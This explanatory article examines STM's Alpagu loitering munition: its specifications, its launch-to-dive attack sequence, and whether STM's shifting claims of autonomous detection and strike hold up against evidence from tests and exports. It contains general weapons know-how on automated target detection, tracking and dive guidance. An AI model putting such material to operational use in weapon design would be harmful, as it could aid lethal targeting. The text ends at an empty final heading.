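# The STM Alpagu loitering munition and its claimed autonomy

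## What the Alpagu is and how it carries out an attack

The Alpagu is an armed drone weighing just under 2 kg that one soldier can carry, launch from a tube and send into a target, where it explodes. It entered Turkish service in 2025. Its maker is STM (Savunma Teknolojileri Mühendislik ve Ticaret A.Ş.), based in Ankara. According to its brochure, STM began in 1991 by supplying engineering and consultancy services to the Turkish armed forces and to the state's defence procurement agency, the SSB, which is still its majority shareholder.

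The Alpagu is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. Bode and Watts (2023) explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that a soldier can launch such a weapon without knowing exactly where or when it will strike, which is seldom true of a guided missile, and that unlike a larger armed drone, it does not survive its attack. STM also makes the better-known Kargu, a four-rotor loitering munition of about 7.6 kg with a 1.4 kg warhead. The much-discussed reports of an autonomous attack in Libya concern the Kargu, not the Alpagu.

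The Alpagu's autonomy is in question largely because of how STM describes it. On its product page, *ALPAGU*, STM calls the weapon an "Autonomous Tactical Attack UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle). It also says that the aircraft navigates by itself while an operator has full control of target detection and engagement, which it calls "Man-in-the-Loop". Both descriptions can be true because flying an aircraft and choosing what it attacks are separate tasks. But STM does not explain what the operator does, and nearly all public information about the weapon, including most trade press coverage, originates with STM.

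### The munition, the launcher and the ground control station

The system has three components. The munition itself is the aircraft, with its camera, computer and warhead. STM's product page gives these figures for the current version, which is lighter than the one the company showed in 2017:

| Specification | STM's figure |
|---|---|
| Weight | 1.95 kg |
| Wingspan | 883 mm |
| Length and body diameter | 653 mm and 105 mm |
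| Warhead | 270 g |
| Endurance | 15 minutes |
| Cruise speed | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Flight altitude | 80–200 m above ground |
| Control distance | 8 km, line of sight |
| Camera | Daylight and infrared |

Control distance is how far the munition can fly from the ground control station without losing its radio link, if no hill or building stands between them. STM's documents differ slightly on some other figures. The English brochure lists a cruise speed of 21 m/s and a maximum of 28 m/s, while the Turkish one, also titled *ALPAGU*, lists a maximum of 30 m/s. Two larger weapons have similar names. The ALPAGU-B weighs up to 20 kg and has a 4 kg warhead, according to STM's *Alpagu B*. The 55 kg ALPAGUT is a joint project with the missile maker Roketsan.

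The launcher is a box 860 mm long and 170 mm wide. A gas generator pushes the munition out with a sudden burst of gas. The wingspan is five times the width of the box, so the wings must stay folded until the munition is out.

The soldier works from a portable ground control station with an 11.6-inch touchscreen and two hours of operating time. The station uses a mesh network, in which radios can relay messages for one another, and it can control several munitions. STM said in its November 2023 export announcement that one station can control four, which can attack the same target or different targets at the same time.

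The defence writer Azman describes the Alpagu's camera as a fixed seeker in *STM Completes ALPAGU Loitering Munitions’ Domestic Delivery*. The Kargu's camera, by contrast, has a 10x zoom and sits on a gimbal, a stabilised mount that lets it tilt independently of the aircraft. With a fixed camera, the aircraft has to turn towards something to look at it, and the picture swings whenever the aircraft banks. STM appears to compensate with a wide field of view, which keeps more of the surroundings in the frame but shows them in less detail. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera had a 60-degree view and the 1,280-pixel width of an ordinary 720p picture. At 300 m, the frame would cover about 346 m across, or fewer than four pixels to the metre. A car seen from the side would be some 17 pixels long and a standing person about two pixels wide. STM publishes neither the field of view nor the resolution,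 so outsiders cannot work out from what distance an operator or software could tell a pickup truck from an armed one.

The fixed camera becomes an advantage during the dive. If it faces forward, keeping the target in the center of the image is nearly the same as steering toward it.

### Launch, flight and search

An attack begins when a soldier or commander decides to send the munition into a particular area at a particular time. *ALPAGU Ready for Duty in the Field*, STM's announcement of the weapon's entry into Turkish service, says a single soldier can set it up and launch it within a minute. It is unclear whether anyone must also enter a route, a boundary or a type of target before launch. STM's brochure says the Kargu flies a mission that its crew plans in the ground station's software, but includes no equivalent statement about the Alpagu.

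Once the munition is in the air, its mission computer and flight control system can fly it along a route without an operator steering, which is called autonomous navigation. In one common form, the operator enters a series of coordinates and the aircraft flies from one to the next. STM also offers remote control, which doesn't necessarily involve a joystick. Bode and Watts quote Steve Gitlin of AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, explaining that the operators of his company's munitions only indicate what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. The Alpagu may work similarly, but STM gives no details.

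The brochure also does not explain what the munition does if the radio link fails on the way. It describes a separate capability called KERKES, for flying missions without satellite navigation or radio contact, and offers it for both fixed-wing and rotary-wing aircraft. KERKES is not among the Alpagu's listed features.

At 20 m/s, the Alpagu takes 400 seconds to reach a target area 8 km away. That leaves 500 seconds of its 15-minute endurance for the search and the attack. These figures are for still air, a straight flight at cruise speed and no reserve. A headwind of 5 m/s would lengthen the outward flight to 533 seconds and leave 367 for the rest. In a headwind of 12 m/s, the limit STM gives for flight, the munition would run out of endurance after 7.2 km.

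The aircraft circles during the search for a target. TurDef's *ALPAGU Passed Firing Tests* reports that the munition searches for about ten minutes after launch. If that excludes the flight out, the target area can be no more than 6 km away; otherwise, the actual search is shorter than ten minutes. A person could do the whole search by watching video on the touchscreen. Software could also scan the video and draw a box around anything of interest, or it could do the whole search with nobody watching.

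### Finding a target and choosing it

The next two steps are detection, which is finding an object in the camera image, and classification, which is assigning it to a type, such as vehicle or person. In practice they tend to happen together, and an operator does both at a glance if the picture is good enough.

Software usually finds and classifies objects with a learned detector. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of images in which people have marked and labelled the objects. For each new image, the network returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score for how well the contents fit that label. Only boxes that score above a threshold count as detections. Lowering the threshold produces more false targets, while raising it makes the detector miss more real ones. Nobody has to point out an object first. However, the detector can recognize only the types of object in its training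 data, and its accuracy can fall sharply when the light, terrain or viewing angle differs from the training images.

It is hard to establish how much of this the Alpagu does. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, quote STM as advertising software for real-time tracking, detection and classification of objects, and the current product page still mentions deep learning. But on the same page STM describes detection as under the operator's control, and its English brochure lists an "Automatic Target Recognition System" for the Kargu but not for the Alpagu. A detector that highlights vehicles for a human to consider would fit all of these statements. STM does not list the object types the software can recognise or give its error rates.

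Target selection, the decision to attack a particular object, is the step that matters most in law and ethics. Knowing an object's type is not enough to make that decision, because a detector may classify an object as a vehicle with high confidence without any information about who is inside.

"Under operator control" can describe several different arrangements. Bode and Watts set out a scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A person is "in the loop" if they study the target and decide before starting an attack, or if they choose from a list of targets drawn up by software. They are "on the loop" if the software picks a target and they approve it or have only a limited time to veto it. They are out of the loop if the software selects and attacks targets by itself.

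STM does not tie its phrase "Man-in-the-Loop" to any such scale. On that scale, the phrase should mean that the operator chooses the target, but a trade profile by Army Technology says operators can "oversee and authorise actions", which suggests something closer to approval. The same English brochure is more specific about two other STM products. The user of the BOYGA, a drone that drops mortar bombs, selects an object on the video and a tracker follows it. The ALPAGUT finds and evaluates targets itself, then attacks once the user approves. The brochure describes neither procedure for the Alpagu.

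### Tracking, dive and explosion

Target tracking means following an object from one video frame to the next after a person or another system has designated it. The tracker starts with a box around part of one frame, records what that area looks like, and searches near the same place in the next frame for the best match, repeating this many times a second. Unlike a detector, it does not need to identify what the object is, so it can follow a bush as well as a truck. It typically fails by losing an object that passes behind a wall or by switching to a similar object nearby. Many modern trackers use neural networks, so STM's claim of AI-supported tracking does not show that the Alpagu can find a target nobody has pointed out.

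STM describes target tracking more consistently than any other software function. Shephard Media's *Alpagu kamikaze UAV hits the target* reports that the SSB credited image-tracking software with following the target in a live firing in June 2021, though that target was stationary. The published material also doesn't cover what the munition does after losing its target. It could go back to circling and wait for the operator, or it could search for the target again by itself, which can lead it to a different object.

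The munition then dives at the target. The operator could in principle steer it by hand, but a tracker can feed the target's position in the image straight to the flight controls. A 45-degree dive from 120 m, the usual operating altitude in STM's brochures, is 170 m long and takes about six seconds at 28 m/s, which leaves the operator little time to reconsider. STM does not publish the actual angle or dive speed, and a steeper or faster dive would take less time. An operator with four munitions diving at once would have those few seconds for all of them. The radio link is also most likely to fail during the dive, because an aircraft dropping behind a building or a ridge may lose its line of sight to the station. If that happens, the software has to finish the attack or break it off without instructions, and STM does not specify which.

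An electronic proximity fuze sets off the warhead near the target. Video from the 2021 firing shows the Alpagu exploding one to two metres above its target. The safety system must first arm the warhead, and a manufacturer can require a person for this step. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, AeroVironment advertises such an arming sequence for its Switchblade 600. STM says that the Alpagu's safety and trigger system complies with MIL-STD-331, an American military standard for testing fuzes, but does not say who or what arms the warhead.

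The operator can also call off the attack. STM lists mission abort and emergency self-destruction but does not say how late an abort still works or what triggers self-destruction. For the Kargu, the brochure lists both abort and "return home". It lists no return feature for the Alpagu, so calling off an attack may well mean destroying the munition.

### Which of these steps would make it an autonomous weapon

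An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Autonomous navigation does not meet that definition, because it only controls how the aircraft gets from one place to another. Tracking a target that a person marked does not meet it either. Bode and Watts therefore class homing on a target designated by an operator as a mobility function, and automatic target recognition as a targeting function.

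The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition for destroying air defence radars, is the standard example of a weapon that does meet the definition. Its crew chooses an area and launches it. The Harpy then searches for radar signals that match its programmed frequencies and can dive on a radar emitting them without further human approval.

A Harpy-like mode can be technically close to an operator-controlled one. The difference is whether the software waits for a person before attacking. A tracker needs a box around the target to start from, which a person can draw on the touchscreen or a detector can supply. The camera, computer and wings are the same in both cases, and a video of the munition hitting a truck would look the same too.

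Bode and Watts find four points at which the operator of the Harop, a later Israeli munition with a camera, can exercise control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target before authorising the attack, and aborting. The Alpagu has remote control, a camera and an abort mode, so it appears to have the equipment for all four. However, STM has not published whether the Alpagu's software requires an operator to inspect the target before the munition dives.

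## What STM has said about the weapon's autonomy

Between 2017 and 2026, STM shifted its emphasis from the Alpagu's software to its operator. In 2017 the company advertised software that detected and classified targets, and in mid-2021 it credited the weapon with an "autonomous precision strike" in promotional text. Since the second half of 2021, it has generally said that an operator carries out or controls the attack. It has not said whether the software also changed.

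The table sorts these statements by function. "Not stated" means that the text does not mention who or what performs the function.

| Date | Navigation | Detection and classification | Tracking | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 trade reports | Autonomous or manual | Software | Software | Not stated |
| June 2021 capability list | Autonomous or remote | Software | Software | "Autonomous precision strike" |
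| Brochure, about August 2021 | Fully autonomous | Software | Software | "Fully performed by the operator" |
| November 2023 release | Completely autonomous | Under operator control | Software | Under operator control |
| Brochure, about June 2024 | Autonomous or remote | Not stated | Listed, without details | Not stated |
| October 2025 release | Completely autonomous | Under operator control | AI-supported software | Under operator control |
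| January 2026 release | Not stated | Entirely under operator control | AI-supported software | Entirely under operator control |
| Current product page | Fully autonomous | Entirely under operator control | Not stated | Entirely under operator control |

STM describes detection and then "engagement", the military term for attacking a target, but never mentions target selection as a separate step. The decision to attack a particular object is presumably part of one or the other.

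### The 2017 claims and the aircraft they described

The earliest description dates from August 2017, shortly before STM introduced the weapon. MilitaryLeak's *ALPAGU Tactical Attack UAV* (2017) reported that the weapon had autonomous and manual modes, and that it "facilitates its autonomy" through computer vision and deep learning. The software was supposed to track, detect and classify targets such as vehicles and people. In December, when STM exhibited the weapon in Bogotá as the Alpagu 2, Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) printed a nearly identical sentence. Because two outlets are unlikely to have written it independently, the sentence probably came from STM, and the two reports amount to one claim by the manufacturer.

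EDR Magazine's *Killer drones from Turkey* (2017), written about the same exhibition, adds that the algorithms allowed the Alpagu "to navigate by video". Software can do this by measuring how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next, or by matching landmarks to stored images. The magazine does not explain which method STM used, or whether video replaced or supplemented satellite navigation. STM does not repeat the claim in its later releases and brochures for the Alpagu. The magazine also writes that the aircraft dives "once the target has been identified", but does not specify who identifies it.

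These claims concerned a considerably larger aircraft than the one STM sells now:

| Specification | 2017 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.7 kg | 1.95 kg |
| Wingspan | 1,250 mm | 883 mm |
| Length | 650 mm | 653 mm |
| Warhead | 500–600 g | 270 g |
| Range or control distance | 5 km | 8 km |
| Endurance | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cruise speed | 58 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Maximum height above ground | 400 m | 200 m |
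| Launch method | Compressed air | Gas generator |

The 2017 version weighed nearly twice as much as the current one, and its warhead was a hand grenade from the Turkish munitions maker MKEK. According to EDR Magazine, it could reach 130 km/h in a dive; STM gives no dive speed for the current version. STM has not said which parts of the camera, computer or software it kept in the lighter aircraft. EDR Magazine expected production to start only in March 2018, so the claims came before any production model and are better evidence of what STM wanted to build than of what the current weapon can do.

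### From "autonomous precision strike" to the operator

The claims continued after the change of aircraft. When STM test-fired a lighter Alpagu with live ammunition in June 2021, trade sites published a list of capabilities for a 1.9 kg weapon. Otonom Haber's *ALPAGU Fixed Wing Smart Hitter Drone with Ammunition on Test Firing* (2021) lists "autonomous precision strike" and the real-time detection, identification, tracking and classification of objects. TurDef published nearly the same list, along with a sentence about algorithms "that we have developed with national facilities". The "we" can only be STM, so TurDef evidently copied the company's text.

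Neither outlet explains what was autonomous about the strike. The phrase could mean that software steers the final dive towards a target an operator has marked, as it does in many guided weapons, or that software picks the target. The SSB's own account of the firing mentioned only one software function, image tracking.

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces there had used STM's other munition, the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters. The panel described such weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator. STM rejected the suggestion, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the Kargu used autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". In remarks relayed by EurAsian Times (2021), he said that an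 operator pressed a button to attack and could cancel at any time before the strike.

STM's next known brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, has no printed date, but a timestamp in its file name corresponds to 13 August 2021. "Autonomous precision strike" no longer appears among the Alpagu's capabilities. STM says the operator carries out the whole strike, which it again calls "Man-in-the-Loop", and it uses the same sentence for the Kargu. The timing suggests that STM rewrote its material because of the Libya report, though the company has not said so.

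The August 2021 brochure still lists "Embedded and Real-Time Object Tracking, Detection and Classification" for the Alpagu. STM evidently saw no conflict between having software find and label objects and having an operator carry out the strike. Güleryüz made the same distinction for the Kargu, saying that the software may tell a person from a vehicle but a human gives the order to attack.

The older wording still circulates. Army Technology's *Alpagu Tactical Attack UAV, Turkey* lists the current version's dimensions alongside "autonomous precision strike capabilities" and the man-in-the-loop principle. A reader could easily conclude that STM makes all these claims today.

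### What STM has said since 2023

When STM announced the Alpagu's first export in November 2023, it said that the munition "navigates completely autonomously" and "can detect and destroy targets under operator control". This wording is looser than the 2021 version because it describes the munition, rather than the operator, as carrying out the strike, though still under the operator's control. STM also said that image-tracking software follows the target and that a "fire control system" based on image processing makes the strike precise.

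STM claims in the same release that one station can control four Alpagus, but it does not specify how many people work at the station. A single operator searching with four munitions 8 km away, each with about 500 seconds left after the flight out, could give each video feed an average of 125 seconds of undivided attention. Software that highlights possible targets would make the job easier, but STM does not mention any when it makes this claim. It also does not claim that the four munitions share information or divide targets among themselves.

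STM's next brochure, which apparently dates from June 2024 based on its file name, no longer lists object detection and classification among the Alpagu's capabilities, although it lists both for the Togan, STM's surveillance drone. STM may have removed the detection software from the weapon, or it may have just shortened the list. The brochure also omits the man-in-the-loop sentence for the Alpagu but keeps it for the Kargu. This omission is probably an editing choice, since STM used a similar sentence for the Alpagu in its release seven months earlier and again in 2025.

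When the Alpagu entered Turkish service in October 2025, STM repeated its 2023 sentence about autonomous navigation and operator control word for word. However, it replaced the term "image-tracking software" with "AI-supported, state-of-the-art image processing system". STM did not explain the change, which could be a new tracker based on a neural network or a new name for the old one. The company also wrote of precision strikes "against designated targets", which is consistent with a tracker that follows an object after someone marks it. It no longer said how many munitions one station could control, only that a mesh network allows a station to control several. That network carries video and commands but does not determine how autonomous the munitions are.

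STM made its firmest commitment to operator control in January 2026, when it announced a sale to a European country. STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) says that both munitions "operate entirely under operator control" in target detection and engagement.

### Can autonomous operation and operator control both be true?

On its current product page, STM says that the Alpagu "can operate autonomously or with remote control" and that target detection and engagement are "entirely under operator control". Taken literally, the first statement covers the whole attack and so contradicts the second.

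STM's Turkish brochure applies the words "autonomously or with a remote flight control system" specifically to navigation (*seyrüsefer*), a qualification the English page appears to have lost. The brochure is also recent, since its file name dates it to 24 October 2025, the day STM announced the Alpagu's entry into service. If the brochure is more accurate than the English page, either software or a remote operator flies the aircraft, and the operator controls everything else.

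Detection is harder to reconcile with the phrase "entirely under operator control". STM says on the product page that deep learning helps the Alpagu act against fixed and moving targets. If the deep learning only tracks objects that an operator has marked, then the operator does all the detecting and the page is consistent. But if the software also finds objects, the phrase can only mean that the operator supervises it and may ignore or overrule what it finds. STM dropped detection and classification from the 2024 brochure, which favours the tracking-only explanation, but only weakly, because STM has never said that it withdrew the function.

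Even the January 2026 wording concerns how people operate the weapon. STM does not say that the software cannot attack without a command. "Man-in-the-Loop" would be accurate whether the software prevents the munition from diving until an operator designates a target and confirms the attack, or only training and the customer's rules require those steps. In the second case, a customer might change the practice without changing the weapon.

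### The ALPAGU-B and "fully autonomous strike power"

STM returned to bolder language in May 2026, when it presented the larger ALPAGU-B at the SAHA 2026 exhibition. According to STM's *ALPAGU's "Big Brother" Takes the Field* (2026), the new weapon "autonomously detects and tracks both moving and stationary targets" and destroys them in a dive. That sentence does not mention an operator, and the phrase "Man-in-the-Loop" does not appear in the release.

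STM promises that "full operational control remains with the user at all times", but it bases this promise on the abort and self-destruct modes, which are both ways of stopping an attack. On Bode and Watts's scale, a person who can only stop an attack is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

Güleryüz went further in the same release, saying "we are completing our fully autonomous strike power at every level". He had just said the ALPAGU-B fills the gap between the Alpagu and STM's long-range munitions, so "every level" would seem to include the small Alpagu, which would contradict what STM had said about it four months earlier. But Güleryüz uses "autonomous" loosely. In the January release he spoke of STM's "autonomous product family" while the company assured readers that both munitions were under operator control. He may have meant little more than "unmanned". The statement that the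 ALPAGU-B autonomously detects targets is harder to explain this way, because it describes a specific function.

STM makes more limited claims in its other documents on the ALPAGU-B, the web page and the brochure. In both, it describes navigation as autonomous or remote and mentions AI-supported image processing for guidance, but it does not repeat the claim of autonomous detection. The basic figures also differ between the two. The web page lists an endurance of 30 minutes, a maximum altitude of 500 m and a cruise speed of "25 m/h", presumably a misprint for 25 metres per second. The brochure lists 40 minutes, 1,000 m and 108 km/h (30 m/s).

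The discrepancy affects how long the weapon could search for a target. At its full control distance of 40 km, it would have 200 seconds left by the web page's figures and nearly 18 minutes by the brochure's. Field tests had just begun when STM announced the weapon, so the company may not have settled its specifications. The ALPAGU-B weighs about ten times as much as the Alpagu and has room for a different computer and camera, so STM's claims about it do not establish what the smaller munition can do.

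### Claims that belong to the Kargu

Accounts of the Alpagu can also go wrong by borrowing claims about the Kargu. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019) reports that Murat İkinci, then STM's general director, said a group of Kargu drones all had artificial intelligence and facial recognition. The newspaper took his remarks from another Turkish daily, *Hürriyet*, and at least one figure in its account is doubtful. It quotes him as saying that the drones weigh "less than 70 kilograms each", when a Kargu weighs about 7.6 kg. The article is weak evidence even for the Kargu, and it does not mention the Alpagu.

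The Alpagu's fixed, wide-angle camera would also be poorly suited to recognising faces. With the 60-degree view and 1,280-pixel picture assumed earlier for illustration, a face 15 cm wide would cover about eight pixels at 20 m. At that distance, a munition flying at 28 m/s would be less than a second from impact.

In January 2026 STM said that the Kargu can fly missions without satellite navigation and can operate in swarms. It made neither claim about the Alpagu in the same release. If the Alpagu depends on satellite signals, an enemy who jammed them might disable its autonomous navigation, and an operator would have to guide it by video for as long as the radio link lasted. STM offers its KERKES system for such conditions, but reports having integrated it into a different aircraft, the Togan.

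STM's most far-reaching claim about target choice also concerns a swarm of Kargus. After a live-ammunition test in 2026, STM said that drones with anti-personnel or armour-piercing warheads can "autonomously distinguish between personnel and vehicle targets and engage accordingly". TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* calls the test a basis for giving the Alpagu swarm capabilities. This is plausible for a munition that soldiers can launch quickly in large numbers, but it is the trade site's expectation about a future product. TurDef also notes that the limits of the swarm's behaviour remain undisclosed.

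### What STM has not published about the software

STM has not published a technical evaluation of the Alpagu's image-processing software or described the data used to train it. An army that expects to fight in snow or forest would need to know whether the training images included those conditions. The nearest thing to a list of target classes is the phrase "vehicle, person etc.", which STM wrote in 2017 about the heavier aircraft. These categories do not distinguish soldiers from civilians or army trucks from delivery vans.

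Error rates matter most if the software detects targets. Suppose a detector examined ten frames a second during a 500-second search and wrongly marked a vehicle in 0.1% of them. It would produce about five false alarms per flight. An operator could quickly dismiss these, but a munition that attacked the first object its software marked would often hit the wrong thing.

The conditions of STM's tests are equally unclear. A hit on a firing range shows the munition can reach its target, but to judge the software, outsiders would also need to know whether an operator marked the target first, what else was in view, what the light and weather were like, and how many attempts failed.

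## Tests, deliveries and exports

The Alpagu entered Turkish service more than eight years after its first public showing. During those years, STM and the Turkish procurement agency reported a live firing on a range, four hits in a military exercise and a first export. Their accounts support the claim that the munition can fly, follow a target and hit it, but none describes a test of whether its software can find or choose a target without human help.

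### Delivery dates from 2017 to 2023

STM unveiled the Alpagu in May 2017 at IDEF, a defence fair in Istanbul. It expected the weapon to enter Turkish service by the end of that year, according to C4Defence's *STM-made Alpagu In Serial Production* (2017). The date then slipped repeatedly:

| Date of statement | Speaker | Statement about the Alpagu |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | STM | In Turkish service by the end of 2017 |
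| October 2017 | Procurement agency | Mass production has begun |
| December 2017 | EDR Magazine | Production expected from March 2018 |
| April 2018 | Davut Yılmaz, then STM's general manager | Exports most likely from early 2019 |
| June 2020 | STM | Deliveries to start in 2020 |
| September 2021 | Özgür Güleryüz | In Turkish service very soon |
| Early 2023 | Güleryüz | In Turkish service within a very short time |
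| November 2023 | Güleryüz | Contract talks with the Turkish military under way |

The announcement of mass production was premature at best. It came from STM's customer, the procurement agency, whose head, İsmail Demir, was also STM's chairman, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey’s 'kamikaze drone' is ready for action* (2017). The newspaper credited the 3.7 kg aircraft with "autonomous precision strikes on moving targets", much the same phrase that trade sites published in 2021, but mentioned no test.

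Two months later, EDR Magazine still expected production to start the following March. In April 2018, Daily Sabah's *Local kamikaze drones see high foreign demand* (2018) quoted Yılmaz as saying that the Kargu was finished "in every sense", while Alpagu exports would have to wait until the next year. He was then exhibiting an enlarged "Block II" Alpagu. By June 2020, STM was describing the Alpagu as weighing less than 2 kg. Any factory-built Alpagus from 2017 or 2018 were probably of a design that STM later replaced.

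STM published its 2020 promise on its own website, in *New domestic-made UAV set to join Turkish arsenal* (2020), but oddly attributed the information to sources who asked not to be named. The company was still testing the weapon and hoped to finish soon, according to Daily Sabah's *New kamikaze drone ALPAGU expected to join Turkish security forces* (2020). Defense Mirror also reported a plan for Alpagus and Kargus to fly different missions in the same swarm. STM has since tested a swarm of Kargus, but it does not mention a mixed swarm in its accounts of the Alpagu's trials.

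In early 2023, Güleryüz explained the delay in an interview with the state-run Anadolu Agency, which the Turkish site Haber Aero republished. He said that STM had completed design and production long before, but had needed to resolve "certain sensitivities" about storing the weapon. He did not elaborate. A munition like this may sit in a depot for years and must then work within a minute, and its battery and explosive can both deteriorate. STM was also still testing hydrogen to launch the Alpagu. Güleryüz did not attribute the delay to the software's ability to recognise targets.

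In a later, more critical article, apparently from 2023, Haber Aero reported that STM had still not begun serial production and that three African countries had dropped plans to order the Alpagu because they could not get a firm delivery date. The site names neither the countries nor its sources, so the claim about lost orders is much less well supported than the missed dates, which STM's own statements confirm.

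### The firing at Aksaray and the exercise at Kars

The best-documented test took place in mid-June 2021 at the Aksaray range in central Turkey. The SSB, the procurement agency, said that the Alpagu flew for about ten minutes, followed its target with image-tracking software and destroyed it. Shephard Media reported that the target was stationary and that the agency's video showed the munition exploding one to two metres above it. Other reports, including MilitaryLeak's *Turkish Made Alpagu Kamikaze Drone Successfully Hits Target with Live Ammunition* (2021), repeated the agency's statement and do not independently confirm it. The SSB is STM's majority shareholder as well as its customer, but outsiders could at least examine the video.

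The firing tested several parts of the weapon at once. At the current version's cruise speed, the aircraft would fly 12 km in ten minutes. That is more than the 8 km control distance, so it presumably circled or doubled back before it attacked. The dive is demanding for a tracker because the target grows rapidly in the image. In the earlier example of a 170 m dive, the target would look about 85 times wider from 2 m away than at the start. A working proximity fuze should produce an explosion just above the target.

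STM says the Alpagu can attack moving targets, which are harder to track than stationary ones. But neither STM's account of Aksaray nor the SSB's describes such an attack.

STM also says that four Alpagus hit "the identified target with full accuracy" in the Haydar Aliyev Exercise of 2023, which the Turkish and Azerbaijani armed forces held at Kars, in north-eastern Turkey. The company's export announcement of November 2023 is the only known source for this. STM does not say how many munitions the soldiers launched, from what distance, or whether one ground control station controlled all four. Even four hits from four launches would be a small sample. A munition that hits its target 47% of the time would still hit four times out of four in about one series in twenty.

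The people running the trials at Aksaray and Kars appear to have known the target in advance, which limits what a hit can show about autonomy. The tracker works the same way whether an operator or a detector marked the target, so a hit doesn't show which of them did.

A hit would also show little about the quality of a detector, if there was one. On an empty range, software that marked any dark shape on bare ground could succeed as often as software that recognised trucks. To test detection, engineers would have to fly the munition without telling the software where to look. They would include civilian vehicles that resembled the targets and some areas with no targets, and count false alarms and missed targets as well as hits. To test target selection, they would also need to see what the munition did when no operator intervened, and the most informative flight might be one in which it found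 no valid target and attacked nothing.

### The first export and the Turkish purchase

STM announced the Alpagu's first export in November 2023. It said it had delivered a first batch to an unnamed country and would deliver more. The Turkish military had not yet bought any. Güleryüz said contract talks were under way and promised "a large number" once they ended. Haber Aero reported that STM would find it hard to export the weapon to other countries before Turkey adopted it. Foreign armies often prefer weapons that the manufacturer's own country uses, because they can see how well those weapons hold up in service.

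Some sources report that Turkey had the Alpagu much earlier. Artificial Weapons' *STM Alpagu*, an anonymous online listing, calls it "deployed" and dates the Turkish procurement to 2021. OECD's *Turkey Deploys AI-Enabled Autonomous Strike Drones ALPAGU and KERKES System* (2022), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, announces a deployment in its headline, but its machine-written summary mentions only a plan to deploy.

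STM's account is more credible because the company had every reason to advertise a sale to its own country's army, yet acknowledged in 2023 that the weapon was not in the Turkish inventory. The confusion is understandable after so many announcements that production or delivery was imminent. The Artificial Weapons listing also says that the munition can select the highest-priority target in an area by itself. STM's known statements about the Alpagu do not go that far, and a listing that is wrong by years about the procurement is weak evidence for the claim.

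On 24 October 2025, STM announced that the Alpagu had passed its acceptance tests and entered Turkish service, and that domestic deliveries were complete. Azman pointed out that STM did not disclose how many it had delivered. The completed order could therefore have been for a few dozen munitions or for thousands.

A buyer uses acceptance tests to check that a product meets the contract. If the Turkish contract required software that detects targets, these tests should have measured how well it detected them. If the contract required only a tracker and a video link, the Alpagu could have passed without detection software. STM has published neither the requirements nor the results.

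The weapon may have changed between the two sales. STM gave its range as 10 km in the 2023 announcement and 8 km in 2025, without explaining the difference. The company may have measured more cautiously the second time or fitted a different radio. The first foreign customer and the Turkish forces may therefore have slightly different versions, and no public source confirms that they have the same software.

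### The European contract

On 16 January 2026 STM announced its first European sale of the Kargu and the Alpagu, to an unnamed country that belongs to both NATO and the European Union. More than 20 countries fit that description. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reports that the company confirmed the contract to the defence publisher Janes, also without naming the buyer.

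Some headlines reported the contract as a delivery. Army Recognition's *Türkiye’s STM Delivers KARGU And ALPAGU Loitering Munitions To European NATO Country* (2026) describes a contract in its text. *Turkish “Kamikazes” Open NATO and EU Doors*, published by a Turkish site, goes further, saying in its headline that the drones "enter the inventory of European armies", in the plural. STM itself wrote that integration work was still to come, and it does not appear to have announced a delivery since.

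That work is the new element in this sale. STM is to mount both munitions on armoured vehicles, and Army Recognition expects crews to be able to launch them from inside. STM will also connect the munitions to the customer's battle management system, software that typically shows commanders where friendly and enemy units are and carries orders and reports.

With such a connection, a scout's report of an enemy position might reach the munition's operator within seconds, without anyone reading out coordinates over the radio. This would automate sending the target's location, but not the decision to attack it. However, a commander some distance away might make that decision instead of the operator, by picking the target from a map and leaving the operator only to confirm that the video shows the right object. STM has not said what information the systems will exchange or who will authorise an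 attack.

### Foreign users and combat use

STM said in the same announcement that its drones were in service in 15 countries on four continents. That figure covers all of STM's drones, and the Alpagu accounts for little of it. According to earlier sales figures reported by Janes, STM had sold the Kargu to more than ten countries and the Togan surveillance drone to two, and had only just won its first order for the Alpagu. Valpolini (2025), in *IDEF 2025*, also puts the Kargu alone at more than ten countries. The 15 also include the new European customer, which had only signed a contract.

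STM has announced two export customers for the Alpagu. They must be different countries, because the 2026 contract was the weapon's first in Europe. As of December 2026, no known report names either.

Two more recent news stories concern other weapons. In August 2026, Yıldırım (2026) reported in *AKINCI'dan ateşlenen ALPAGUT hedefi tam isabetle vurdu* that an ALPAGUT, a munition nearly 30 times as heavy as the Alpagu, had hit its target "autonomously" (*otonom olarak*) after being launched from an Akıncı, a large Turkish armed drone. Valpolini confirms the statement in STM's brochure that the ALPAGUT waits for a person's approval before it dives. If the crew followed that procedure in the August test, "autonomously" described the flying and not the decision to attack. In November 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Milli kamikaze FPV "STM ALKAN" Türk güvenlik güçlerinin envanterine girdi* reported STM's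 first deliveries of the ALKAN, a drone formerly called the KARGU FPV.

It is less clear whether anyone has used the Alpagu in combat. In January 2026 STM said that Turkish security forces "actively" used both the Kargu and the Alpagu, and that both had performed well in the field. The Alpagu had entered service only 12 weeks earlier. In the same release, STM said that security forces had used the Kargu in counter-terrorism and cross-border missions, but said only that it had designed the Alpagu for such missions. In 2023 STM had called the Kargu, but not the Alpagu, "combat proven".

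No documented combat attack by an Alpagu has come to light. One could have gone unreported, since armies seldom publicise individual strikes and a munition this small leaves little wreckage. But STM's statement about active use does not establish that anyone has fired an Alpagu at an enemy, because forces that train with a weapon are also actively using it.

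## How outside researchers assess the claims

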